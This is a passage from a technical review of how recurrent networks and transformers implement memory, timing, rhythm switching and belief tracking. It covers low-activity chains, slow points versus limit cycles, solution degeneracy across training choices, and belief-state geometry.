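| Network | Input strength | Sum of squared weights | Total activity | Noise in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mode, $a=0$ | 148 | 22,000 | 11,000 | 0.5 |
| One mode, $a=0.9$ | 1.65 | 3.5 | 13.6 | 3.2 |
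| One mode, $a=0.99$ | 1.05 | 2.1 | 55 | 4.8 |
| Chain, $g=1$ | 0.90 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Chain, $g=10$ | 0.09 | 101 | 7.5 | 536 |

Longer chains reduce activity further. Qian and Pehlevan proved that total activity can't fall below $T/N$ in a network of $N$ units, and that a long chain with strong connections and well-chosen inputs comes within a factor of about 3 of this limit. With 50 units and $T=5$, the chain's total activity would be about 0.3, compared with 13.6 for the best single mode. Such a chain needs many large weights, so the best length depends on how large the penalty on weights is relative to the penalty on activity. They estimate that making the penalty on weights 16 times smaller doubles the best length, but caution that the exact relationship depends on the kind of chain they assumed.

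Qian and Pehlevan also built a network from rotations at multiples of one frequency. The rotations cancel for most of the delay and all line up at time $T$. If the connections also amplify activity along the readout, total activity falls in proportion to $1/N$, as it does in the chain. But the rotations line up again at $3T$ and $5T$. With the paper's illustrative decay rate, the output at $3T$ would be 37% of the original value, even though no new input had arrived.

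The usual analysis, principal component analysis, would discard unit 2 of the strong chain in the table as noise, because it accounts for only about 0.2% of the total activity. Yet a small push to unit 2 at the start of the delay changes the output 50 times as much as an equal push to unit 1. Qian and Pehlevan found the same mismatch between variance and influence in networks they optimised numerically for low activity.

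### The price in noise

Low activity makes a network sensitive to noise. Let $q(t)$ list how much a small push to each unit at time $t$ would change the output at time $T$. In a linear network that solves the task, the product $q(t)^{\top}x(t)$ equals 1 at every moment of the delay for a pulse of size 1. If the activity is faint, the sensitivity must therefore be high, and the connections that amplify the signal amplify noise as well. Qian and Pehlevan derived the bound

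$$E_x\,E_q \ge T^2$$

where $E_x$ is the total activity and $E_q$ the total squared sensitivity. For $T=5$, a network with a total activity of 0.5 must have a total sensitivity of at least 50. In the two-unit chain, increasing $g$ from 1 to 10 reduces the activity only slightly but makes the noise variance 77 times as large.

The same pattern appeared in networks of 80 tanh units that had to remember either +1 or −1 and report it over a short period. When Qian and Pehlevan mainly penalised the weights, the networks stored the two values at two stable fixed points. When they penalised activity heavily enough, these fixed points disappeared, and the state followed a path along which activity was high only around the readout. These networks were also more sensitive to noise. The exact bound doesn't hold for nonlinear networks, but sensitivity was still roughly inversely proportional to activity.

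They also trained networks with positive, saturating activity to reproduce one signal recorded from the motor cortex of mice during a delayed left-or-right choice. Networks with an intermediate penalty on activity best predicted the held-out response period. As the penalty grew, disturbing activity along low-variance directions became more likely to flip the choice, as in earlier work on this brain area. Only networks trained with noise kept the choice stable when the signal to respond came late or not at all. A mechanism that rarely emerges from default training may therefore be closer to the one a brain uses.

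### Slow points and limit cycles

In those tanh networks, the output before the readout didn't matter. Many animal experiments are stricter, because the animal must withhold its response during the delay. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained about 80,000 vanilla tanh networks on tasks of this kind. In the main task, the network receives one of two cues, keeps both outputs at zero during the delay, and then switches on the output that matches the cue. No signal marks the end of the delay, so the network has to keep time as well as remember the cue, and its state can't stay constant because a constant state would never switch the output on.

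The networks learned two mechanisms. In one, the state creeps through a region of slow points and leaves it when the delay ends. Kurtkaya and colleagues illustrate this with a single variable:

$$\dot x = x^2 + r$$

If $r$ is slightly above zero, there is no fixed point, but the motion near $x=0$ is very slow. A state that starts at 0 escapes after a time $\pi/(2\sqrt r)$, so a delay of 10 time constants requires an $r$ of about 0.025. Halfway through the delay, $x$ is only 0.16. It is about 1 after 9 time constants and about 10 after 9.9, so a high threshold produces an abrupt response at the right time.

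The other mechanism is a limit cycle. In the simplest version, $x(t) = \sin(2\pi r t)$, and the output is on whenever $x$ is negative. For a delay of 10 time constants, half a cycle has to last that long, so the output switches on at time 10, off at 20 and on again at 30. If training covers only the first 15 time constants, the later switching doesn't affect the training loss.

In both the networks with slow points and those with limit cycles, units become active one after another during the trial, so recordings from the trial look much alike. After the trial, the networks with slow points settled into steady activity, while those with limit cycles kept repeating the sequence and responded again without a cue. On the levels of comparison used for universality, the two kinds of network match in behaviour on trained inputs but differ in long-run dynamics and in behaviour on longer trials.

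### How delay and learning rate select a mechanism

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affected which mechanism a network learned. On the project page, Kurtkaya and colleagues show three 100-unit networks trained with a delay of 160 milliseconds, or 16 time constants. The network trained with a learning rate of 1 failed to learn, the one with 0.01 formed a limit cycle, and the one with 0.001 formed slow points. Across the larger set of networks, longer delays also made limit cycles more common.

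The two toy models suggest a reason. In each of them, the error has a V-shaped minimum, so the gradient stays large right next to the solution. If the training step is too big, it carries $r$ into a range where the output never switches on during the trial. Small changes to $r$ then make no difference to the error, the gradient is zero, and learning stops. When the delay and the response have equal length $T$, the largest safe learning rates are

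$$\alpha_{\text{slow points}} \approx \frac{9.1}{T^4}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{limit cycle}} = \frac{1}{24\,T^2}$$

Doubling the delay therefore lowers the limit 16-fold for slow points but only fourfold for limit cycles. The two limits are equal at a delay of about 15 time constants. Below that, slow points tolerate larger training steps than limit cycles do, so the models favour slow points for short delays and limit cycles for long ones.

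These powers depend partly on how one writes the models. If training adjusted $\sqrt r$ instead of $r$ in the slow-point model, its limit would fall as $1/T^2$ too. Adjusting $r$ is reasonable because a bias in a network adds to the rate of change in the same way, but the toy models alone can't establish that limit cycles are easier to learn when delays are long. The trained networks are stronger evidence, because they shifted towards limit cycles as predicted and the longest delay they could learn also followed a power law in the learning rate. When Kurtkaya and colleagues removed the need to delay the output, most of the dependence on trial length disappeared.

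Limit cycles also became much more common when the task required the network to return its output to zero after the response. A limit cycle returns the output to zero as it continues, whereas a network with slow points usually ended in a state that kept the output on. An experimenter might consider this extra requirement minor, and networks trained with and without it can do the shared part of the task equally well.

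The mechanism a network learns can change during training. In one network with a delay of 150 milliseconds, a line of slow points formed early in training, then bent, and finally became a limit cycle. Analyzing the network earlier in training would have led to a different account of how it remembers.

### Steering training away from its usual solution

Kurtkaya and colleagues got different mechanisms from ordinary training, but on some tasks it produces the same one almost every time. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) used their penalty on linear predictivity to look for alternatives. They trained one network in the usual way, a second with a penalty for resembling the first, and a third with penalties for resembling either. Before comparing the networks, they removed the part of the activity that drives the output, since that part must match in any two networks that solve the task.

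One of their tasks was MemoryPro, the delayed-direction task, with delays of varying length. For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks, using ten random seeds at each of four initial weight scales. These networks consistently stored the direction on a ring of persistent states. The first penalised network had no such ring. Its activity rotated throughout the delay, and the direction in state space from which one could read the stored angle rotated with it.

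A rotating memory seems to require a clock, because the same state means different angles at different times. A network could avoid this by storing the angle as the difference between two oscillations. If both advance by 18° per step, one from 0° and the other from the stored angle of 40°, then after seven steps they are at 126° and 166°, still 40° apart. Qian and Pehlevan note that their networks resemble an existing theory of this kind, though they didn't show that the networks use exactly this scheme.

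Qian and Pehlevan tested the penalised networks under conditions that were rare or absent in training, to check whether their solution was just the usual one in a different form. On MemoryPro, the first penalised network did better than the ordinary ones when noise was high and the delay took up most of the trial, but worse when the delay was short. The second did no better than the ordinary networks under any condition. These results confirm that the networks behave differently. They are weak evidence that rotating memories are generally more robust, because the comparison included only one network from each round of the method.

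### What agreement between networks can show

The penalised training succeeded, which shows that a ring isn't the only solution. All 40 ordinary networks formed one, so their agreement reflects a shared bias as well as the demands of the task. The agreement among the thousands of networks that stored three bits at stable points may also reflect a shared bias, since Qian and Pehlevan found alternatives for that task too. Comparing LSTMs, GRUs and vanilla networks doesn't rule out such a bias, because gradient descent trains all of them. Changing the architecture tests whether a mechanism depends on the update rule, but finding out whether the task needs that mechanism requires a different training objective or a proof.

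But the usual solution has advantages. The penalised networks were typically less accurate under the conditions they were trained on, and their outputs in the flip-flop task had small but visible errors, so requiring higher accuracy might rule some of them out. In the linear example, a persistent mode also has small weights and tolerates noise much better than a strong chain. To predict what an ordinary trained network will do, it is enough to know that training reliably favours one solution, even if others are possible. That bias is a poorer guide to brains, which learn in different ways and under different constraints.

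None of these three studies trained a gated network. Qian and Pehlevan's bounds and the minimum-weight result are for linear networks, and their remaining experiments used tanh or similar saturating units. Kurtkaya and colleagues trained only vanilla tanh networks with a fixed time constant. The closest evidence on gates comes from Driscoll and colleagues, who included leaky GRUs among their multitask networks. However, they compared which units were active in each period and didn't look for alternative ways of storing a value.

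Gates could change both results. A GRU unit with no recurrent weights keeps 99% of its value at each step if its update gate has a bias of about 4.6. The input then has to lower the gate briefly to let a new value in. Small weights would no longer favour a single slow mode along the readout, because every unit could be slow without recurrent weights. This would be consistent with the many slow modes that gated networks had in the selective integration task. A gate that made units ten times slower would also shorten Kurtkaya and colleagues' delay of 16 time constants to 1.6, which, on their theory, should make slow points easier to learn. They suggest that the adjustable time constants of LSTMs and GRUs could overcome the limit on learning rates, but they didn't test this.

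## Why networks trained on one task can differ

Networks that perform a task equally well can solve it in different ways internally, which is called solution degeneracy. Its known causes include the random starting weights, the activation function, the training method and the difficulty of the task. Some of these causes make networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. Changing the learning rate was enough to change how networks bridged a delay, and penalizing similarity led to solutions that ordinary training almost never finds. On some tasks, networks differ even when they are trained the same way.

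### Random starts in a two-unit network

*Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) trained 10,000 networks, each with two tanh units, on a minimal task. The state started at (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) at time 10, and training adjusted only the four recurrent weights. Some networks developed a stable fixed point near the target, and others developed a limit cycle that passed near it. In others, the state passed through the target and then decayed to zero.

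Turner and colleagues also analysed a linear version with two steps, $h_t = W h_{t-1}$, which is simple enough to solve by hand. Call the state after the first step $(p, q)$. If $q$ isn't zero, the two steps determine all four weights:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} p & -p^2/q \\ q & (1-pq)/q \end{pmatrix}$$

Each choice of the intermediate state therefore gives one network that solves the task.

| State after step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | What follows |
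|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | the state stays at the target |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.25) | it decays to zero |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 0) | it circles forever |
| (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | it jumps back and forth |

All four networks have zero error, because the task ends at step 2. Gradually moving the intermediate state through the upper half of the plane can turn any of the first three networks into another without failing the task along the way. But no solution has $q = 0$, since a state that is still on the horizontal axis after one step never leaves it. The fourth network is therefore on a separate island of solutions, and small training steps can reach it from the others only by passing through networks that fail. Turner and colleagues found the same mixture of continuous families and islands in the tanh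 networks, and concluded that the starting weights largely determine where training ends.

### Sorting trained networks into classes

To test whether larger networks converge on one solution, Turner and colleagues trained 400 vanilla tanh networks on each of three tasks. In delayed discrimination, the network compares the heights of two pulses separated by a delay. In interval discrimination, it reports which of two intervals was longer. In interval reproduction, a "Ready" pulse and a "Set" pulse arrive 20 to 50 steps apart, and the network must produce a "Go" pulse the same interval after "Set".

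These networks compute largely with states that are still moving, which a list of fixed points describes poorly. Turner and colleagues therefore reduced each network to a different kind of graph. They ran the network without input until its state stopped or began to repeat, which could be long after a normal trial would have ended. They then went back to points where the task could deliver a pulse, injected one, and ran the network on from there. Where two of the resulting paths converged, they merged them, using the score

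$$\frac{2\,\lVert h - h' \rVert}{v(h) + v(h')}, \qquad v(h) = \lVert F(h, 0) - h \rVert$$

The score is the distance between two states divided by how far the network's state moves in one step. The final step of the method compresses the merged paths until each node stands for a set of states with the same output and the same possible pulses before and after. Two networks belong to the same class if their compressed graphs match.

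Two networks trained on interval reproduction illustrate what the graphs capture. In one, the Ready pulse sent the state around a loop, where it could circle for any length of time until the Set pulse moved it to another region for the second count. The other network used a single path for both counts. The Ready pulse started the state along the path, and the Set pulse moved it to a point from which the rest of the path took the right time. If the Set pulse came too late, the state reached the end of the path and the network produced its Go pulse early. Both networks reproduced intervals of 20 to 50 steps accurately, and their behaviour differed only on longer ones.

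Most of the 400 networks fell into a few classes. Four classes covered 93% of them on interval reproduction, and four covered 88% on interval discrimination. The networks trained on delayed discrimination varied more, with eight classes covering only 69%. Some of these stored the height of the first pulse at slow points, while others stored it on limit cycles, even though the delay varied and the second pulse could arrive at any phase of the cycle.

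The number of classes depends partly on the method. A stricter merging threshold would split some classes. Two of the four main classes on interval reproduction differed only in what happened after the Go pulse, so someone who cared only about normal trials would count them as one. The 400 networks had four sizes, from 20 to 50 units, so random starts may not account for all the variation.

Turner and colleagues repeated the interval reproduction experiment with 400 GRUs and 400 LSTMs. Five classes covered 87% of the networks in each design. Some classes appeared in all three designs, but in different proportions, and the most common class among GRUs was absent or very rare among vanilla networks. Comparing one network of each design can therefore be misleading. Suppose two designs both learn solutions A and B, one in a ratio of 70 to 30 and the other in a ratio of 30 to 70. Two networks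 picked at random would have the same solution 42% of the time if they came from different designs, and only 58% if they came from the same design.

These results seem to contradict those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who trained thousands of networks and found that most agreed on fixed-point topology. Turner and colleagues call the conflict superficial. When they trained vanilla networks on the contextual integration task from that study, all the networks formed an approximate line attractor, and their responses to unusual inputs differed only in degree. Turner and colleagues conjecture that networks agree when a task requires an informative output at every step, as storing bits and producing sine waves do, and diverge when only one output at the end matters. Sentiment classification fits this conjecture even though only the output after the last word counts, because a review can end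 anywhere and the network therefore needs a usable total after every word. The conjecture would be easy to test by training networks on one task with and without a required running output.

### Silencing a rhythm or cancelling it

A more recent study found variation between training runs that did not show in the output at all. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants*, trained 20 networks of 100 tanh units to switch between rhythms in four frequency bands: theta (4 to 7 Hz), alpha (up to 13 Hz), beta (up to 29 Hz) and gamma (up to 50 Hz). A brief pulse selected the band, and the network had to maintain the rhythm on its own after the pulse. The output was the unweighted average of all the units. Training rewarded only the share of the output's power in the selected band, and it also adjusted how quickly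 each unit responded.

There are two ways to remove a rhythm from an average. Each unit can stop producing it, or the units can produce it at opposing phases. Take two units with activities

$$r_1 = \sin(2\pi \cdot 10t) + \sin(2\pi \cdot 20t), \qquad r_2 = -\sin(2\pi \cdot 10t) + \sin(2\pi \cdot 20t)$$

Both oscillate at 10 Hz, but their average contains only the 20 Hz rhythm.

When the 20 networks switched from alpha to beta, seven suppressed the alpha rhythm in individual units. The other 13 kept it, but the units' alpha oscillations cancelled out when combined. In one of these 13, the average unit's alpha oscillation nearly doubled after the switch, yet the combined alpha signal was only 0.02% of what it would have been with all units in phase. Yamaguti and Nakamura classed a network as cancelling if its units kept more than a tenth of their alpha amplitude on average. This threshold is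 low, but the networks formed two separate clusters, so its exact value probably matters little.

Other features were the same in all or nearly all runs. Fast-responding units carried the high frequencies, and in every network they were more strongly connected to one another than slow units were. To test the units' causal role, the researchers froze some of them at their average activity. Freezing the fastest 10% removed almost all beta and gamma power, while freezing the slowest 10% left a median of 79% of beta power and 96% of gamma power.

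Runs did differ in how the beta and gamma rhythms shared fast units, with the correlation between units' amplitudes in the two rhythms ranging from 0.46 to 0.92. Networks with slower units tended to share more, but the evidence is weak ($p = 0.048$). In one network where the two rhythms shared most of their active units, the switch between rhythms shifted the average activity of the whole network. This moved the state from near one unstable fixed point, around which activity rotated at 27.7 Hz, to near another, around which it rotated at 34.4 Hz. The same linear explanation applied to the earlier sine-wave networks, but here it rests on one example.

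### Inhibition or saturation

Random initialization produces variation among networks of the same design, whereas the activation function can push a whole population of networks towards a different solution. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, compared networks with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units, whose activity lies between 0 and 1. They trained each type with and without Dale's law, a biological constraint under which a unit either excites or inhibits all its targets. They trained 100 networks of each of the six kinds and used the 50 most accurate in the main analysis.

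Tolmachev and Engel mainly used a variant of the contextual integration task, in which the network chooses left or right from evidence about either motion or colour, depending on the context. A second task was to respond only if an input exceeded 0.5, and a third was to remember a number and report it when signalled. They report that their main observations on the first task generalised to the other two.

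Across 50 combinations of context and evidence, the stable fixed points of ReLU and sigmoid networks clustered at two ends of the state space, one for each choice, with unstable points in between. The irrelevant evidence moved the stable points only a little. In tanh networks, the fixed points were spread almost evenly over two sheets, one for each context, so the state still contained much of the information about the irrelevant evidence. The fixed points of networks with random or shuffled weights hardly depended on the activation function, so training created these differences.

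To find out how the networks ignored irrelevant evidence, Tolmachev and Engel fitted a small circuit to the activity and outputs of ten networks of each kind. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the context input inhibited the units that received the irrelevant evidence. In tanh networks, it pushed those units to the upper flat part of their activation curve, where further input has almost no effect, and pushed the units that received the relevant evidence to the lower flat part. The two groups cancelled each other out until relevant evidence moved the second group onto the steep part of the curve.

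This matters for novel stimuli. For example, suppose a ReLU circuit receives irrelevant evidence $s$ through a unit with activity $[s-1]_+$, and a tanh circuit receives it through one with activity $\tanh(2+s)$.

| Irrelevant evidence $s$ | Change in the ReLU unit | Change in the tanh unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.035 |

If training uses evidence no stronger than 1, both circuits appear to work. At a strength of 2, the evidence overcomes the inhibition in the ReLU circuit, but the tanh unit is saturated, so its output can barely change. When Tolmachev and Engel made irrelevant evidence stronger than in training, trained ReLU networks became sensitive to it, and sigmoid networks behaved similarly. They also used each network type's circuit to predict its responses outside the training range. The predictions differed between types, and simulations of the full networks confirmed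 them.

The difference between sigmoid and tanh networks is particularly informative because the two functions are nearly the same: $\sigma(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh(z/2)\big)$. If units have adjustable constant inputs and no constraint such as Dale's law applies, rescaling the weights and adjusting those inputs turns a sigmoid network into an equivalent tanh network. Both kinds could therefore have learned either circuit. Training probably favoured inhibition in sigmoid networks because the sigmoid's lower limit is zero, so a strongly inhibited unit is silent. A tanh unit at its lower limit still sends a signal of −1, which other units have to cancel.

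Tolmachev and Engel present their findings as evidence against the assumption that the choice of activation function doesn't matter, which the 2019 claim of shared topology had supported. The two studies conflict less on topology than this suggests. The 2019 comparison ignored the positions of fixed points, while Tolmachev and Engel aligned the fixed points of two networks and measured the remaining distance between them. By their measure, two networks with the same number of stable and unstable points can still count as different. They also held the evidence inputs at many constant values, whereas Maheswaranathan and colleagues held them at zero. The 2019 study had also found that fixed-point topology clustered by activation function on contextual integration.

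Tolmachev and Engel's results conflict with the idea that shared topology means a shared mechanism. Their networks solved the task equally well, but they selected evidence in different ways and made different errors on stronger stimuli. Comparing only the topology would miss these differences, because every network has two choices and a boundary between them. The fitted circuits explained between 71% and 92% of the variance in the networks' activity, and they had to use the same activation function as the network. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so a ReLU circuit could never have shown saturation. The behaviour on stronger stimuli is better evidence that the mechanisms differ, because it doesn't depend on the circuit fits.

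### Rewards or correct answers

All the networks discussed so far were trained by supervised learning, in which the loss function compares the output with a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions and receives rewards. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, 2025) used both methods to train vanilla ReLU networks of 250 units on two decision tasks. One task had a single stream of evidence, and the other had two streams and a context input that selected between them. They stopped training each network when it reached 95% accuracy.

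To see how the networks represented the evidence, they kept the stimulus on for much longer than in a normal trial. A ReLU network follows a linear rule as long as the same units stay active:

$$h_{t+1} = W_{\text{act}}\, h_t + s$$

Here $W_{\text{act}}$ contains the weights between active units, and $s$ is the constant input. Kononov and colleagues counted an attractor as a fixed point if every eigenvalue of $W_{\text{act}}$ had magnitude below 1. If a complex pair had magnitude above 1, they counted it as a quasi-periodic oscillation, whose growth stops when some units switch on or off.

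Supervised networks settled at fixed points for almost all stimuli. Networks trained by reward oscillated much more often, especially when the evidence was weak, although they stored the final choice at two stable fixed points. A wider spread of random starting weights made oscillations considerably more common under reward training but had almost no effect under supervised training.

Kononov and colleagues attribute the difference to the exploratory nature of reinforcement learning and suggest that the oscillations help the network integrate ambiguous evidence. They didn't test this by suppressing the oscillations, and acknowledge that they could be a by-product. Another possible cause is the supervised loss, which specified the correct output at every step, including the waiting period, and so may have discouraged oscillations that a reward would have allowed. Kononov and colleagues also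 report that the attractors kept changing long after accuracy levelled off, so stopping every network at 95% accuracy may have meant comparing the two methods at different stages of development. The study tested one algorithm of each kind on closely related tasks, so it shows that the training method can change the attractors, but not which part of the method does so.

### Difficulty, feature learning, size and penalties

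Huang and colleagues measured several causes of variation on the same scale. They trained 3,400 vanilla tanh networks under 68 conditions, with 50 random starts for each. The tasks were storing bits, producing sine waves, comparing two pulses across a delay, and path integration, in which the network tracks its position in two or three dimensions from its speed and direction. All networks trained on the same task had to reach the same low error. They then measured how much the 50 networks in each condition differed in their dynamics (using dynamical similarity analysis), their weights (after renumbering the units to match as closely as possible), and their errors on trials with longer delays or durations.

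| Factor increased | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | falls | rises | falls |
| Feature learning | falls | rises | rises |
| Network size | falls | falls | falls |
| Penalty for high rank or many connections | falls | falls | falls |

They report the sizes of these effects as curves. For scale, the distances between different networks' dynamics averaged about ten times the distances between two samples of activity from the same network.

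Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding independent channels, such as more bits to store. In the pulse comparison, they also lengthened the delay or required the network to report the size of the difference as well as its sign. The extra report led the networks to form additional line attractors. All three changes had the same effect on dynamics, weights and errors.

Feature learning is how much training reshapes a network's internal activity, rather than slightly adjusting the activity produced by the random starting weights. Researchers call training with little feature learning "lazy". Huang and colleagues controlled the amount of feature learning by dividing the network's output by a number $\gamma$. For example, suppose the output is $aw/\gamma$ and both weights start at 1. Raising the output by 1 means raising $aw$ by $\gamma$. If the weights change equally, each grows from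 1 to only about 1.005 when $\gamma = 0.01$, but to about 3.3 when $\gamma = 10$.

This helps explain why networks' dynamics can become more alike while their weights become less alike. A lazy network relies on its random starting features, so its dynamics differ from those of other networks, though its weights barely move. With strong feature learning, the task shapes the dynamics, but each network's weights move further from where they started. Suppose two networks start with independent random weights of length 1, about 1.41 apart. If each then moves by 0.2 in an unrelated direction, the distance rises to only 1.44, but if each moves by 1, it rises to 2. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks also made weights move further, which links the first two rows of the table.

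Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on ordinary trials, but it made their errors larger and more variable on longer trials. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks overfit to the trained durations. Networks that behave alike on familiar inputs may therefore differ on new ones.

The results for weights need caution because the distance depends on how large the weights are. Doubling all the weights in two networks doubles the distance between them, and a penalty that shrinks every weight brings the networks closer even if their patterns of connection differ as much as before. Network size causes a similar problem, because Huang and colleagues divided the distance by the number of weights when comparing networks of different sizes. With their standard random starting weights, which get smaller as the network grows, this division alone would put two untrained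 networks of 256 units about eight times closer than two of 64 units, if we ignore the renumbering. The fall in the third row may therefore be weak evidence about training.

The measure of dynamics may have a milder version of this problem. The distance between two samples from the same network also fell from the easiest to the hardest version of every task, by a quarter to a half when comparing the midpoints of the reported ranges. Some of the agreement on harder tasks could therefore come from the measure. Dividing each distance between networks by the corresponding distance within a network would show how much of the effect remains.

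Larger networks also don't always have more consistent dynamics. Widening a network tends to make training lazier, so for the main comparison Huang and colleagues scaled weights and learning rates to hold feature learning roughly constant. Without this scaling, the widest networks on the three-bit task became lazier and their dynamics varied more. A larger network trained in the usual way therefore won't necessarily have more typical dynamics.

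The evidence for other kinds of network and other measures is limited. GRUs showed the same effects of difficulty on dynamics and weights, but Huang and colleagues tested them only on sine waves. Representational geometry, measured with SVCCA, didn't follow the pattern for dynamics.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Cao and Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which says that solutions should become less dispersed as tasks become harder, because fewer networks can satisfy stricter requirements. For a fixed kind of network, part of the argument follows from logic. If $S_1$ is the set of networks that satisfy one requirement and $S_2$ is the set that satisfy another, then the set that satisfy both is $S_1 \cap S_2$, which can't be larger than $S_1$.

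In the linear two-unit task, infinitely many networks reach (0, 1) at step 2, including ones that then stay there, decay, rotate or jump back and forth. Requiring the state to be at (0, 1) at step 3 as well forces $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, which leaves only the first network in the table. This suggests that Turner and colleagues' conjecture is plausible, because requiring an informative output at every step imposes many constraints that a single response at the end doesn't.

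But a smaller set of solutions isn't necessarily less spread out. For example, if ten networks lie along a line, with eight at 0, one at −1 and one at +1, the average distance between pairs is 0.4. If a new requirement eliminates the eight in the middle, the remaining two are 2 apart. Training also doesn't sample solutions evenly, so training on a harder task could find solutions in a more varied part of a smaller set.

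Some harder tasks replace a requirement of an easier task instead of adding one. For example, a network that must respond after 20 steps no longer has to respond after 10. In the networks of Kurtkaya and colleagues, longer delays made limit cycles more common and slow points less common, so difficulty changed which solution training tended to produce. Difficulty also needs to be defined independently of whether networks agree, because calling a task hard on the grounds that networks agree on it would make the principle circular.

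Huang and colleagues describe their results as empirical support for the principle. The results support it well for behaviour on longer trials and, subject to the caution about distances, for dynamics. The weights, however, varied more between networks when tasks were harder. A network of 128 units has 16,384 recurrent weights, and a task constrains them only through their effect on the output. Harder tasks can therefore narrow the range of dynamics even though many different sets of weights still produce those dynamics. The principle seems to hold best for the properties that a task constrains most directly.

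Huang and colleagues compared vanilla networks with other vanilla networks and GRUs with other GRUs, so their results also reveal little about whether different designs learn similar mechanisms. Designs can differ when a task gets harder, because the added requirements may rule out every solution for one design but not for the other. In counting tasks, GRUs and LSTMs both stored a movable count when the numbers stayed below 21. But strings of hundreds of letters require small, equal steps, which an LSTM can keep taking and a GRU with tanh candidates can't.

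## From the three architectures to transformers and state-space models

Unlike LSTMs, GRUs and vanilla networks, a transformer has no hidden state of fixed size. At each position it can use every earlier symbol through attention, which takes a weighted average of vectors computed at those positions. A mechanism that appears in both transformers and recurrent networks therefore can't depend on recurrence. In the counting experiments, small transformers recomputed the count at every step, while GRUs and LSTMs stored it. The best evidence that the two kinds of network share a mechanism concerns belief states, which a network needs when hidden conditions produce the symbols it reads.

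### Updating a belief over two symbols

Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it emits a 1 or a 0, then switches states with probability 0.1. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. An observer sees only the symbols. The belief state is the probability the observer assigns to each hidden state, given the symbols so far.

Before the first symbol, the belief is (0.5, 0.5). After each symbol, Bayes' rule updates the belief by multiplying each probability by the chance that its state would emit that symbol, rescaling the results to sum to 1, and allowing for a possible switch between states.

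| Symbol | After multiplying | After rescaling | After a possible switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.740, 0.260) |
| 0 | (0.148, 0.208) | (0.416, 0.584) | (0.433, 0.567) |

The observer now slightly favours B, because the 0 is more recent than the 1. The same symbols in the opposite order would give (0.567, 0.433).

One formula covers all three steps. For each symbol $x$, let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The belief $\eta$, written as a row, then becomes

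$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of the symbol.

If the machine never switched, each 1 would add $\ln 4$ to the log-odds of A and each 0 would subtract $\ln 4$, so the observer would keep a running total, as the sentiment networks do. Evidence integration is therefore the special case of belief tracking without switching. Switching makes the total leaky, so older observations count for less, and it keeps the belief in A between 0.1 and 0.9.

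### Belief geometry in transformers

With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3, a process with three hidden states whose possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. They computed the correct belief for every input sequence and fitted a linear map (with a constant term) from the transformer's activations to those beliefs. They took the activations from the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. Projected onto a plane within the stream's 64 dimensions, the activations closely reproduced the fractal.

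A flexible map can produce a desired picture from unrelated data, so they ran several controls. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

In Mess3, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief, so a network that stored only its next-symbol prediction might still appear to represent beliefs. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1, and repeats. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its represented beliefs matched the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31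 for distances between next-symbol predictions. This geometry was present in all the layers taken together, but not in any single layer.

### The same test on recurrent networks

Keenan Pepper reported in a 2024 hackathon project that recurrent networks represent the same geometries. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) made a broader comparison in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, training a transformer, an LSTM, a GRU and a vanilla tanh network on each of four processes. Every network had four layers of 64 units and was trained on sequences of eight symbols.

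Three of the processes have no exact description with a finite number of hidden states. A short vector can still describe them, with the same update formula as before, but its entries need not be probabilities. The words "quantum" and "post-quantum" refer to the mathematics of these vectors, while the data are ordinary symbols and the networks run on ordinary computers.

| Process | Symbols | Smallest exact model | Free numbers in the belief | Free numbers in the next-symbol prediction |
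|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | three hidden states | 2 | 2 |
| Bloch Walk | 4 | one quantum bit | 2 | 2 |
| FRDN | 2 | one three-level quantum system | 3 | 1 |
| Moon | 3 | a three-dimensional post-quantum model | 2 | 2 |

For the transformer and the LSTM, Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between pairs of mapped beliefs with the angles between the true ones on Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon. The $R^2$ was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every case. For the GRU and the vanilla network, they plotted the errors of the linear map, which were lower for the correct geometry than for either control in all four processes. They describe the results for all the designs as consistent and don't rank them. They trained only one network for each combination of design and process, so small differences between designs could be differences between training runs. The transformer needed different training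 settings on FRDN and Moon, while the same settings worked for every recurrent network.

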